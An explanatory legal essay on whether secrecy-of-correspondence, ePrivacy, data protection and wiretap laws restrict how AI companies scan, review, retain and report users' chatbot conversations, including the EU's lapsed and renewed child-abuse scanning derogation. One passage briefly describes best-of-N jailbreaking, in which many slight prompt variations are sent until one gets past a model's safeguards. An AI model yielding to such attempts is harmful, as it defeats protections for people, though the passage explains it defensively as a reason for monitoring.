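# How privacy and secrecy-of-correspondence law limits the safety monitoring of AI conversations

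## What is monitored in AI conversations, and which laws protect them?

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor users' conversations to stop people from using the model to hurt others. Software checks messages for signs of violence, fraud, child abuse and other misuse. Employees or contractors read some of the flagged messages, and in a small number of cases the company tells the police. This means a stranger may read a conversation the user thought was private, and most legal systems have old and fairly strict rules about that. The best known is the secrecy of correspondence, which bars the state and those who carry a message from opening or disclosing it. The rule began with sealed letters, and lawmakers and courts later extended it to telephone calls and electronic messages. Whether it covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. Laws on private life, data protection and wiretapping may also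 apply.

The legal scholar Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, observes that users often speak to a chatbot as they once spoke only to a doctor, a lawyer or a diary, while the law treats the conversation as an ordinary record. The chat format seems to encourage this openness. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American developers and pointed out that a chat may disclose far more context about a person than a search query or a form. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that these conversations deserve the protection that society gives to talks with a doctor or a lawyer. He made exceptions for serious misuse, which automated systems would watch for, and for the gravest risks, such as threats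 to someone's life, which might go to human review.

Those exceptions correspond to real cases. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, Reuters, 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that ran a dating scam against Indonesian men and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Other accounts impersonated real lawyers to target people who had already lost money to fraud. People planning harm use the same chat interface as people confiding in the model, sometimes with much the same words, so a provider (the company that runs the model and receives the prompts) cannot find the harmful conversations without in some way examining the private ones.

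### One conversation, step by step

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He noted her hobbies and the places she went, and described waiting for her in a sports centre car park, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. His messages went through most stages of a monitoring system.

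The first stage is automatic. A program called a classifier scores the conversation for signs of a given kind of misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools, including reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. No person sees the conversation at this stage, but the software has to process the messages of people who have done nothing wrong to tell them apart from those who have.

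Checking messages one at a time is often not enough to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each request may look unremarkable, and the attack is visible only in the series. Since June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has therefore kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing.

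If the software detects enough cause for concern, it flags the conversation, and a person may then read it. At OpenAI, the reviewer sees the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The company says it does this because software can detect a signal without identifying what the user meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules or escalate the case for closer examination.

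Companies differ in who can read users' conversations. Under the policy for its most capable models, Anthropic by default lets none of its staff read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after it has been flagged, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows a wider group to read chats, including trained reviewers at outside service providers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those firms, but a name or address typed into a chat may still identify the user. Users can turn off the Keep Activity setting to stop reviewers from reading their future chats for product improvement, but they cannot opt out of review for safety.

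These descriptions come from the companies themselves and cover their procedures more than how well they work. By contrast, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One woman who used to read the messages felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

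Users usually notice monitoring only when their account is restricted, if they notice it at all. The measures in OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) range from a warning to the loss of access, and users can appeal. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one in ten of those that users contested. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from a country where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the total is not a count of dangerous people. The great majority of banned users never appealed, so the reversals don't give an error rate either.

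OpenAI investigates a limited subset of conversations in more depth and notifies the police when one indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps the criteria flexible, reasoning that a user may be dangerous without having stated the target, the means and the time. In the Florida case, as 박 recounts, OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns, so even in this case the messages were unreliable evidence of the facts.

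How often AI companies make referrals to law enforcement is only partly public. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for judging the number. Christakis counts the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada among the episodes that show the stakes, and finds that the criteria and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

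OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material separately, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house whose staff review each report and send it to the police. A report may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic filed in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images not previously known. Another 193 concerned other matters, such as grooming or trafficking.

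Finally, monitoring can extend how long a conversation is stored. A user who deletes an ordinary Claude chat can expect it to be gone from the company's storage within 30 days. If the chat is flagged, the company may keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google keeps chats that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. Stored conversations outlast the decisions they were kept to support, and can later reach people who had no part in the monitoring, such as an investigator, an opponent in a lawsuit or a thief.

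### From the sealed letter to the telephone

The secrecy of correspondence is older than the idea of a right to privacy. *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen, 2019) traces it to the medieval post, which rulers treated as a royal privilege and at first leased to private operators such as the House of Thurn und Taxis. Merchants depended on the post for news from distant markets, and early guarantees of confidentiality served more to maintain their trust in it than to protect intimate secrets. Kings later nationalised the post because it was profitable, starting with Louis XI of France in 1464. This gave governments control of their countries' letters, which they habitually opened.

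Revolutionaries and constitution-writers reacted to that practice. Early drafts of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 contained a right to the secrecy of letters, which the drafters regarded as part of the freedom to express opinions. They left it out of the final text as redundant. Most European constitutions of the nineteenth century included it as a restraint on the state. States later brought the telegraph and the telephone under the same monopoly, and some extended the constitutional right to cover them, though not always quickly. The Dutch constitution added both in 1983. The American constitution has no clause on letters, but in 1877 the Supreme Court derived a similar protection for sealed mail from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

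When the state ran the post and the telephone exchange, a secrecy rule that bound the state also bound the carrier. That ended in the 1990s, when the European Union opened telecommunications to competition and private companies took over the networks. The EU responded with rules for these companies, first in 1997 and then in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. The secrecy of correspondence now binds both the state and the businesses that carry messages.

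Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen find that the modern right to secrecy of correspondence is based on privacy, freedom of expression and trust in the carrier. They also explain why it protects a business order as fully as a love letter. If only private messages were protected, someone would have to open each message to find out whether it qualified, which would already breach its secrecy. Automated scanning raises the same problem, because the software must process a message before it can classify it as harmless.

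### Four bodies of law

EU law now refers to communications secrecy as confidentiality of communications. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit by national law listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications over public networks and services. This rule protects companies' messages as well as individuals'.

The fundamental right to private life and correspondence ranks above such legislation. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees it in the member states of the Council of Europe, and Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats it almost word for word. A public authority may interfere with the right only if a sufficiently precise law allows it, the measure serves a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. The last condition includes proportionality,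 which means that the interference must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim.

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about an identifiable living person, whether or not it was ever part of a message. It regulates the use of that information more than it forbids it. Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the grounds listed in the regulation, such as consent or legitimate interests. Legitimate interests allow processing without consent unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh them, and Google relies on this ground to detect abuse in Gemini chats. The United States has no general federal law of this type, as King and colleagues note, and relies on a patchwork of state laws.

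The United States does have laws on wiretaps and stored messages. The federal Wiretap Act covers the interception of communications in transit. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when a provider may disclose stored messages and when the government may compel it to.

These laws overlap, and complying with one does not guarantee that a company complies with the others. A European company could have a valid legal basis under the GDPR for reading a message and still break a communications secrecy rule by reading it.

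### The distinctions that matter

Lawyers distinguish the content of a communication from its traffic data, also called metadata. In a letter, the content is what is written on the page, and the traffic data is what is written on the envelope. In a chatbot conversation, the prompts and replies are content, while the time, account and network address are traffic data. In its 1984 *Malone* judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that records of the numbers a person dials also fall under Article 8. It applied a less strict test to them, partly because a telephone company needs such records to bill correctly. Government requests to AI companies follow a similar division. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data and 75 for content.

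A carrier of a message is in a different position from a party to it: a postman who opens a letter violates its secrecy, but the addressee does not. A chatbot provider resembles the addressee because its own model writes the answer, but it also resembles the carrier because few users think they are writing to its employees.

State surveillance and private monitoring fall under different rules. The European Convention binds states, and nobody can use it to sue a company directly. But the Court has derived "positive obligations" from Article 8, so a state can violate the Convention by failing to protect people against intrusion by private parties. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen, effective protection requires laws that limit what communication providers may do with the messages they handle. The line between state and private monitoring becomes harder to draw when a company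 scans because a government has told it to, or gives the results to the police.

The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. The provider of a consumer chatbot is normally the controller. If a bank builds a customer service on the provider's model, the bank is a deployer, meaning a business that uses an AI system in its own work. The bank will then usually be the controller and the provider its processor, under a contract such as the Data Processing Addendum Anthropic has with its business customers. Safety monitoring fits these roles awkwardly, because the provider examines its customer's data for its own purposes rather than on the customer's behalf.

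A law may prohibit a provider from disclosing messages. An exception to that prohibition, such as one for emergencies, permits disclosure but does not require it, whereas a court order creates a duty to disclose. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over user data only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that the emergency route leaves it considerable discretion. Some exceptions also expire. EU lawyers use the term "derogation" for an exception that suspends a rule for a stated purpose, usually for a limited time. A company that scans messages under a derogation loses its permission to do so when the derogation expires.

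## Does the secrecy of correspondence cover a conversation with a chatbot?

In Europe, the secrecy of correspondence probably does not stop a chatbot provider from reading what its users type, although it does bind the companies that carry those messages over the internet. This conclusion follows from a chain of EU definitions, and mostly from the word "interpersonal". Germany's telecommunications regulator has explicitly stated this conclusion. Much of the rest is inference from laws written with letters, telephones and messaging apps in mind.

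### The chain of definitions

Osborne Clarke's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications and the digital Omnibus* (2025) reproduces the text of the ePrivacy Directive with the European Commission's proposed amendments. Article 5(1) of the directive bans anyone other than the users from intercepting communications, unless the users concerned consent or a law authorises it. Article 2(d) defines a communication as information that a finite number of parties exchange over a publicly available electronic communications service. This definition does not require two human beings, and a recital treats even a film that a video-on-demand service sends to an identifiable subscriber as a communication.

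So a prompt may well be a communication. It reaches the chatbot provider over an internet connection, and internet access is an electronic communications service, so the internet company is not allowed to read the prompt in transit. The chatbot provider, however, is at the other end of that connection. The Directive applies to data processing connected with the provision of electronic communications services, and on the usual reading the chatbot provider owes confidentiality only if the chatbot is itself such a service. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen note that scholars disagree about how far Article 5(1) applies beyond these services.

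The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of "electronic communications service" from general telecommunications law. Until December 2020, the term meant, roughly, a service that mainly conveys signals. This covered telephone companies and internet access providers but not Gmail, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in June 2019. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), usually called the European Electronic Communications Code, then widened the term. The legislators explained that people were replacing calls and text messages with equivalent online services, and that users do not care whether a provider conveys the signals itself.

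The European Union's Code recognises three kinds of electronic communications service: internet access, services that mainly convey signals, and interpersonal communications services. A chatbot could fall under the Code only as the third kind, because its provider does not supply the user's internet access or carry signals for anyone else. The Code also excludes services that provide content, which is a further obstacle to coverage because the provider's model writes the replies.

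Article 2(5) of the European Electronic Communications Code defines an interpersonal communications service as one, normally provided for remuneration, that enables a direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information between a finite number of persons, where those who start or join the exchange choose its recipients. A chatbot meets these conditions, except that it is doubtful whether the exchange is "interpersonal". Even a free chatbot can count as a paid service, because the recitals treat personal data and exposure to advertising as remuneration. The exchange is interactive because the recipient can respond, the number of participants is finite, and the user chooses the recipient by deciding to write to the chatbot.

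Recital 17, which explains the definition, refers to communications between natural persons. It also covers companies where natural persons act on their behalf or are involved "at least on one side of the communication". It excludes exchanges between machines but does not mention exchanges between a person and a machine, so it does not settle whether a conversation with a chatbot is "interpersonal". The better reading seems to be that it is not, because a language model is neither a natural nor a legal person, and nobody at the company is communicating when the model answers. A lawyer for the users could still argue that it is enough to have the user, a natural person, on one side and the provider, a legal person, on the other.

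### The German regulator's answer

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications regulator, addressed this question in July 2025 in its *Hinweispapier zur Einstufung von nummernunabhängigen interpersonellen Telekommunikationsdiensten*, which is guidance for companies that want to know whether German telecommunications law treats their service as interpersonal. Section 2.2.3 excludes communication between a natural person and a machine from this category, and gives voice assistants and chatbots as examples. It defines a chatbot as a technical system that holds a dialogue in speech or text, whether it follows fixed rules or uses artificial intelligence. Modern language models clearly fit that definition.

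In the same passage, the regulator accepts that a person who writes to a company's mailbox takes part in interpersonal communication. Software may sort or even answer that mail, but the example is still consistent with the regulator's position because it concerns the e-mail service that carries the message. That service owes secrecy to both the customer and the company, while the company itself can read its own mail.

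The guidance isn't binding on the courts. The Bundesnetzagentur presents it as its current understanding of the law, notes that some questions of interpretation are before the courts, and says it may revise the text in response to their decisions. It cites recital 17 and the official explanation of the German statute for excluding chatbots. As shown above, the recital is less explicit than the guidance.

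An American provider could not avoid German telecommunications law by being based abroad. The regulator applies the law to any service that people in Germany use, and it treats a German-language version or a listing in the German app store as sufficient evidence. On this view, providers such as OpenAI fall outside telecommunications secrecy because of the kind of service a chatbot is, rather than their location.

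### What follows in German law

Germany implements Article 5(1) through section 3 of the TDDDG, its statute on data protection in telecommunications and digital services. The official explanation, reproduced in GvW Graf von Westphalen's *Telekommunikations-Telemedien-Datenschutz-Gesetz*, confirms this and adds that the section continues an older telecommunications rule almost unchanged. The statute uses the Telecommunications Act's definitions, which the Bundesnetzagentur was interpreting. If a chatbot is not a telecommunications service under that Act, its provider has no duty of secrecy under section 3.

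The duty is strict. According to the English translation in DATUREX's *Confidentiality of Communications*, a telecommunications provider may not learn the content of a message, or who took part, beyond what it needs to provide the service and protect its technical systems. It may use what it learns for another purpose only if a statute allows this and expressly refers to telecommunications. A duty to report certain planned crimes takes precedence.

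If section 3 did apply to chatbots, a provider could still let its model process a prompt, because the model cannot answer otherwise. It could probably also look for attacks on its own systems. Searching every conversation for signs of a planned assault or a dating scam would be much harder to justify, because the service works without it. The regulator's reading of one word removes what could have been German law's most serious obstacle to misuse detection.

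Section 206 of the Criminal Code, as translated in Bundeswahlleiterin's *German Criminal Code (StGB)* (2019), sets a fine or up to five years in prison for an owner or employee of a postal or telecommunications business who passes protected facts to someone else without authority. An employee of an e-mail company who forwards a customer's message to the police without a legal basis risks that penalty. A reviewer at a chatbot provider probably does not, because the employer isn't in the telecommunications business. This is an inference from the wording, but a fairly safe one, because German constitutional law does not allow courts to extend a criminal offence by analogy, even if a judge thinks chatbot users deserve the same protection.

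Being outside telecommunications law can also expose users to other rules. In *E-Mail-Hosting-Dienst kein Anbieter eines digitalen Dienstes im Sinne des TDDDG* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) held that an e-mail host is an interpersonal service and therefore not a "digital service". The host therefore did not have to disclose account information under section 21 of the TDDDG, which applies only to digital services. The court did not rule on chatbots, but a chatbot that is not an interpersonal service is more likely to be a digital service, and its provider may then have to disclose who holds an account.

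### Carrier or recipient?

The definitions reflect an older idea of secrecy, in which the national rules bind carriers because someone who sends a letter has to trust the carrier with it until it arrives. Bundesnetzagentur's *Postal secrecy and data protection* explains that German postal secrecy binds those who provide postal services as a business or help to do so. Article 321ter in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) covers the staff and auxiliaries of postal and telecommunications organisations, and lifts the penalty if they acted to prevent damage.

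A chatbot provider is arguably the recipient of a prompt, because it does not deliver the prompt to anyone else and the reply comes from its own model. An e-mail service can deliver a message without analysing its content, but a model has to process the whole prompt to answer. A duty not to learn the content would make little sense for a company whose service is to respond to it. American law may lead to the opposite result, since some lawyers there argue that its wiretap statutes protect a prompt even if no human receives it.

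The secrecy of correspondence has never let a person who writes to a company choose which employee opens the letter. Users could still object that they chose to write to a model and not to the company's reviewers, and many would not type the same words if they expected an employee to read them. In 2002 the German Federal Constitutional Court considered telephone calls in which one party had secretly let someone else listen. It held that telecommunications secrecy protects against risks from the transmission and does not protect the trust between the two parties. But it found that using the listener's testimony had violated the other party's right to control their own spoken words. By analogy, a user who objects to a reviewer may have a claim, but probably not one based on telecommunications secrecy.

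The argument that the provider is the recipient is weaker when the user reaches the model through another business. A customer who writes to a bank's chatbot thinks of the bank as the recipient and may not know which company supplies the model, so the provider looks more like an intermediary. If the bank's system passes the conversation to an employee, there is also a person at each end, and the situation is closer to the company-mailbox example than to the chatbot exclusion. The German guidance does not address this arrangement, and a provider that relied on the exclusion here would take a greater legal risk.

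### Do the fundamental rights go further?

The strongest objection to the narrow reading is that the fundamental rights are broader than the ePrivacy rules. Article 7 of the EU Charter protects "communications" and does not limit the word to exchanges between two people. Under Article 8 of the European Convention, the European Court of Human Rights has extended "correspondence" to telephone calls, telexes, pager messages and e-mail. In *Copland* (2007), it also protected information about an employee's personal internet use, which need not involve another person. These rights would very likely protect chatbot conversations from state interception, if not as correspondence then as part of private life.

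German constitutional law supports the same conclusion. Under Article 10 of the Basic Law, the secrecy of letters, post and telecommunications is inviolable, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court treated police surveillance of a suspect's web browsing as an interference with that article. Visiting a website, like using a chatbot, involves exchanging data with a machine, so police who tapped a line to read someone's prompts would probably need a legal basis that satisfies Article 10.

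None of this makes the provider a carrier, but states' positive obligations under Article 8 do extend to private monitoring. In *Bărbulescu* (2017), the Court found that Romania had not adequately protected an employee whose private employer had monitored his instant messages. The employer was not a telecommunications company, so the case suggests that Article 8 can require some protection against monitoring by others too. That protection need not take the form of telecommunications secrecy, and a state could argue that its data protection law already provides it.

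A court could also interpret the Code in light of the Charter and read "interpersonal" broadly enough to include chatbots. But judges may only choose between possible meanings of a text, not rewrite it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen also point out that a private person cannot in principle rely directly on a directive against another private person, so a user would need a national statute whose wording allows the broader reading.

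In 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation that would have widened the rules to protect the transmission of messages between machines, although the European Parliament wanted to delete the recital on the subject. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Europe’s cookie law is really a law about surveillance*, which the digital rights group EDRi republished from Tech Policy Press, Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati (2026) criticise the remaining rules because the protection of a message still depends on legal classifications that users cannot see. This is a fair description of the chatbot problem, but it supports changing the law more than reading the present law differently. Even the 2017 proposal concerned the transmission of machine messages, so it might not have stopped the company at the receiving end from reading them.

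Secrecy of correspondence protects a message whether it is intimate or dull, so a prompt cannot fall under it merely because it is intimate. The sensitivity of what people tell chatbots is instead a reason for professional secrecy, which binds the person who receives a confidence. Altman is in effect appealing to professional secrecy when he draws his comparison with doctors and lawyers. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code imposes that duty on doctors, lawyers and other listed professions, but not on chatbot providers. A legislature that wanted to protect confessions to a model could extend the duty to the provider without treating it as a carrier of correspondence.

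### Japan and Italy

Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of any means of communication, and Article 4 of the Telecommunications Business Act applies this principle to communications that a telecommunications carrier handles. This resembles the European approach, but the Act defines a telecommunications service more broadly. The definition covers both conveying other people's communications and supplying equipment for their communications in other ways, and it does not require the exchange to be interpersonal. Amendments that took effect in 2023 expressly regulate large search engines as telecommunications services, although a person who enters a query is dealing with a machine. It is therefore easier to argue in Japan than in Germany that a chatbot is a telecommunications service. The definition does not settle whether the provider would then owe secrecy for messages addressed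 to its own system.

Article 15 of the Italian constitution declares the freedom and secrecy of correspondence "and of every other form of communication" inviolable, and allows restrictions only by a reasoned judicial order with the guarantees laid down by law. This is stricter than the European Convention, which does not always require a judge. Article 616 of the Penal Code punishes anyone, carrier or not, who reads closed correspondence, including electronic messages, that is not addressed to them. But here too the provider can argue that it is the recipient, since the user addressed the prompt to its service.

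Early official action against ChatGPT in Italy and Japan relied on data protection law. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service in March 2023 under the GDPR, and Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission cautioned OpenAI in June 2023 under the country's personal information statute. These actions suggest that regulators find data protection law easiest to use, but they do not show that the constitutional secrecy of correspondence is irrelevant, because neither authority's main job is to enforce it.

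### Three cases

Germany's regulator says in its guidance that a conversation between one person and a chatbot is not interpersonal communication, so section 3 of the TDDDG does not bind the chatbot's provider. Other member states apply the same EU definition and will probably reach the same result, but the German regulator cannot decide the point for them, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition means. The duty of the user's internet company not to read the prompt in transit has a firmer basis, because it comes from the text of the ePrivacy Directive.

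A group chat on a messaging service is different because Recital 17 and the German guidance both place group chats within the definition, so the messaging company owes the members secrecy. If one member calls an assistant into the chat, the messages between the human members stay protected. A question addressed to the assistant is harder to classify, because it is a message from a person to a machine that the other members can also read and answer. The messaging company probably must treat it like any other message in the group.

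The assistant may also need earlier messages to understand the question. If a member forwards them, the German ruling of 2002 suggests that telecommunications secrecy does not prevent this, because a participant is disclosing the messages. If the messaging company sends the whole thread on its own initiative, it is a carrier disclosing its users' messages. Article 5(1) requires the consent of "the users concerned", and one member's request may not count as everyone's consent. A company that runs both services cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself the recipient, because the other members did not address their messages to the assistant. No authority cited here decides these points.

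The Bundesnetzagentur treats a messaging function in a social network as an interpersonal service in its own right, unless it is a minor feature that cannot be separated from the main service. Under the recitals, this exception is narrow, and their example is a feature that people barely use. By the same reasoning, a popular function that lets several people share one chatbot conversation could bring that part of the service under telecommunications secrecy, while leaving ordinary conversations with the model outside it.

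Finally, a user might paste in a friend's private message and ask the model how to reply. The message was fully protected while the messaging service was delivering it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that telecommunications secrecy no longer protects data once transmission is over and the data are in the recipient's control. The user can therefore share the message without breaching that secrecy, and the provider receives it from someone who was entitled to read it.

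Italian law protects the message for longer. In 2023 the Italian Constitutional Court held that messages stored on a recipient's phone remain correspondence under Article 15 for as long as they are of current interest to the people who exchanged them. That case was about prosecutors who had obtained a senator's messages, so it limits what the state may take and does not necessarily stop a recipient from showing a message to a chatbot. The answer may be different when an AI agent opens the mailbox itself, because the recipient has not chosen which message to share. When a user pastes in a friend's message, the friend's best protection against the provider is probably the GDPR, which applies if the text makes the friend identifiable, even though the friend never agreed to the provider's terms.

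## What does EU law require before private messages may be scanned?

A messaging or e-mail company in the EU may scan its users' private messages only if the users concerned consent or a law lifts the duty of confidentiality. The EU has passed such a law only for detecting child sexual abuse. That law lapsed for almost four months in 2026, and its replacement expires in April 2028. Chatbot providers would face similar limits if a court decided that communications secrecy applied to them too.

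### Why scanning needed a special law

Some e-mail and messaging companies were already scanning for child sexual abuse when only the GDPR governed them. They used hash-matching to find known abuse images, and some used classifiers to look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. On 21 December 2020 the European Electronic Communications Code brought these companies under the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(1) of the directive prohibited the scanning, even though the companies' technology and purpose had not changed.

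The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) contains the text of the present law. According to its recitals, Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive allows member states to restrict confidentiality by national law to fight crime, but not all of them had done so for child sexual abuse. Without such a law, a company could no longer rely on the GDPR to justify scanning private messages.

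As a result, reports of abuse material from EU accounts to NCMEC, the American clearing house, fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to the law firm Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026). The figure counts reports, not children, and the same image can produce many reports, so the loss to investigations may have been smaller or larger than 58%.

In July 2021 the EU responded with Regulation 2021/1232, a derogation that suspended the confidentiality of content and traffic data for this one purpose. Companies still needed a legal ground under the GDPR, because the regulation did not provide one. The legislators extended the regulation once, until 3 April 2026.

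### What a company must do to use the exception

The present regulation keeps the 2021 conditions almost unchanged. Scanning must be strictly necessary to find, report and remove child sexual abuse material, or to find and report grooming. The company must use the least intrusive technology available and may not scan audio.

Software that scans text may look for patterns that point to possible abuse, but it must not be able to deduce the substance of the conversation. To detect grooming, it must rely on objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely presence of a child.

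Before using a technology, the company must assess its effect on data protection and consult the supervisory authority. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. The regulation does not require this for a match with a known image, presumably because someone has already verified that image.

Companies must also tell users that they are relying on the exception and give them a way to complain. They must publish yearly figures on what they scanned and how often the software was wrong. If they find suspected abuse, they may keep the data only as long as they need it, and for at most 12 months.

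### The lapse and the return of the law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the 2021 regulation by two years. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a narrower extension that would last only until August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Under Parliament's version, companies could search generally for known material, but for new images or grooming only after a concrete report, for instance from a user. They could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages.

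The Council, which represents the governments, supported the Commission's proposal without amendment. Talks broke down on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later the European Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the regulation expired after 3 April.

On 2 July the Council adopted a position on a new interim regulation, which sent the matter back to Parliament for a second reading. The digital rights group EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) explains that this favoured the proposal because opponents then needed an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes, to reject or amend it. Every absent member in effect helped the proposal, and more than 100 were absent.

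On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejection, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The text survived because this majority fell short of the required threshold. Amendments to limit scanning to suspects (322 to 255), to forbid searches for unknown material (345 to 237) and to forbid searches for grooming (346 to 254) also won majorities but fell short. Only the exclusion of encrypted messages reached the threshold.

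The Council approved the amended text on 23 July. Hungary voted against and Belgium abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The new rules have applied since 31 July 2026 and run until 3 April 2028. The final text in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) leaves the regulation's number blank, but the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) gives it as 2026/1881.

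### Scanning without permission

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced on 4 April that they would continue scanning even though the ePrivacy derogation had lapsed (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). Freshfields had warned two days earlier that companies would face significant legal uncertainty and that some might suspend their scanning. Three weeks after the lapse, Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*, reported that the four companies faced a growing risk of legal challenges and that lawyers called their position a "gray area".

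"Grey" may be too generous, because the recitals state fairly plainly that the GDPR alone is not enough. A company without a national law to rely on would therefore have had a weak case, but recitals are not binding, and a court would have had to decide.

The European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, sees the gap as proof that the law was needed. The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* puts the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day. That number is hard to reconcile with the announcement of 4 April, in which four of the main companies said they were still scanning and reporting. It looks more like an estimate of how many reports would be lost if every company stopped scanning.

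Users did not clearly gain from the lapse either. The duties to delete data within 12 months and to publish error rates were conditions of the derogation, so they lapsed with it. If a company kept scanning, nobody seemed to be enforcing the prohibition, and its users had fewer specific safeguards than before.

### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. The new regulation does not apply to communications to which such encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" rule out client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it.

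Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal as exempt. The exception is therefore useful only for services whose operators can read the messages, such as ordinary webmail. France accepted the text so that reports could resume, but complained that the wording was very broad. The Council also said that accepting the text did not commit it to the same exclusion in a permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

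### The fight over a permanent law

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent regulation that would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics called it "chat control". EU governments dropped the mandatory orders from their common position in late 2025, and in December they began negotiating with the Parliament and the Commission in meetings known as trilogues.

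The Council wants to permanently allow companies to scan everyone's unencrypted messages without an order. Parliament would accept mandatory scanning, but only of specific suspects and only for known material, with a judge approving each search. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the choice in June as one between voluntary scanning of all users and mandatory scanning of suspicious ones.

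The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without agreement on private chats. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a campaigner's account of the Council's note, reports that governments were divided. Some opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept milder limits on voluntary scanning, such as search plans and review after the fact. According to the anoni.net community's summary of a German diplomatic cable, by mid-November at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary called grooming a red line.

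Child-protection groups argue that scanning technology already works. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that compiles lists of abuse images, described matching known images as effective and privacy-preserving. A coalition of child rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for scanning that also covers grooming. The Commission says legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale.

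This argument is strongest for known images, because the software compares fingerprints without interpreting anything. It is weaker for grooming, where a classifier must judge a relationship from fragments of conversation. The legislators seem to have shared that doubt, since they require a person to confirm each suspicion.

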